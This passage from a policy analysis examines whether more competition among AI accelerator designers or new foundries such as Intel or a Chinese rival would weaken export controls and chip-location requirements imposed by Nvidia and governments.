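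Foreign governments have less influence over Nvidia but still depend on it. Money.pl's *Bruksela reaguje na skandal wokół szefa Nvidii* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, responded to the allegations by saying that the EU should work only with very trusted partners on AI. That would be hard for Europe because so few companies supply advanced accelerators.

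### Whether more competition would weaken governance

More competition among American designers would do little to weaken export controls. The April 2025 restriction stopped sales of AMD's MI308 along with Nvidia's H20, and it would have worked the same way if AMD had held half the market. The competing designers also need TSMC, so a government with authority over the foundry could still stop all of them. Officials would have more companies to inspect, but they could also compare the companies' answers. If Nvidia called a security feature impractical and AMD offered to build it, officials would have reason to doubt Nvidia's claim.

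Competition is a bigger threat to requirements that a designer imposes voluntarily, such as Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds run its location software, than to requirements set by law. If AMD had plenty of accelerators to sell and imposed fewer conditions on buyers, Nvidia might drop the requirement to keep its customers. A law that applied the same requirement to both companies would remove that incentive.

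Without such a law, the designers would have to agree on a common standard. Antitrust authorities might object if competitors jointly refused to supply customers who rejected it. According to Law360, a senior US official said enforcers would need to hear more about proposed AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A single dominant designer can act without an agreement, so legislation is more important in a more competitive market.

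How much a new foundry would weaken governance depends on which governments could regulate it. The US government wants Intel's factories to become an alternative to TSMC. If they made a fifth of the world's accelerators, a government order to TSMC would not cover that fifth. The United States could give Intel the same order, so it would lose little control, though Taiwan would lose some. A Chinese foundry that matched TSMC and sold to designers everywhere would weaken governance much more, because customers could then get advanced chips from a supply chain that neither the United States nor Taiwan could stop.
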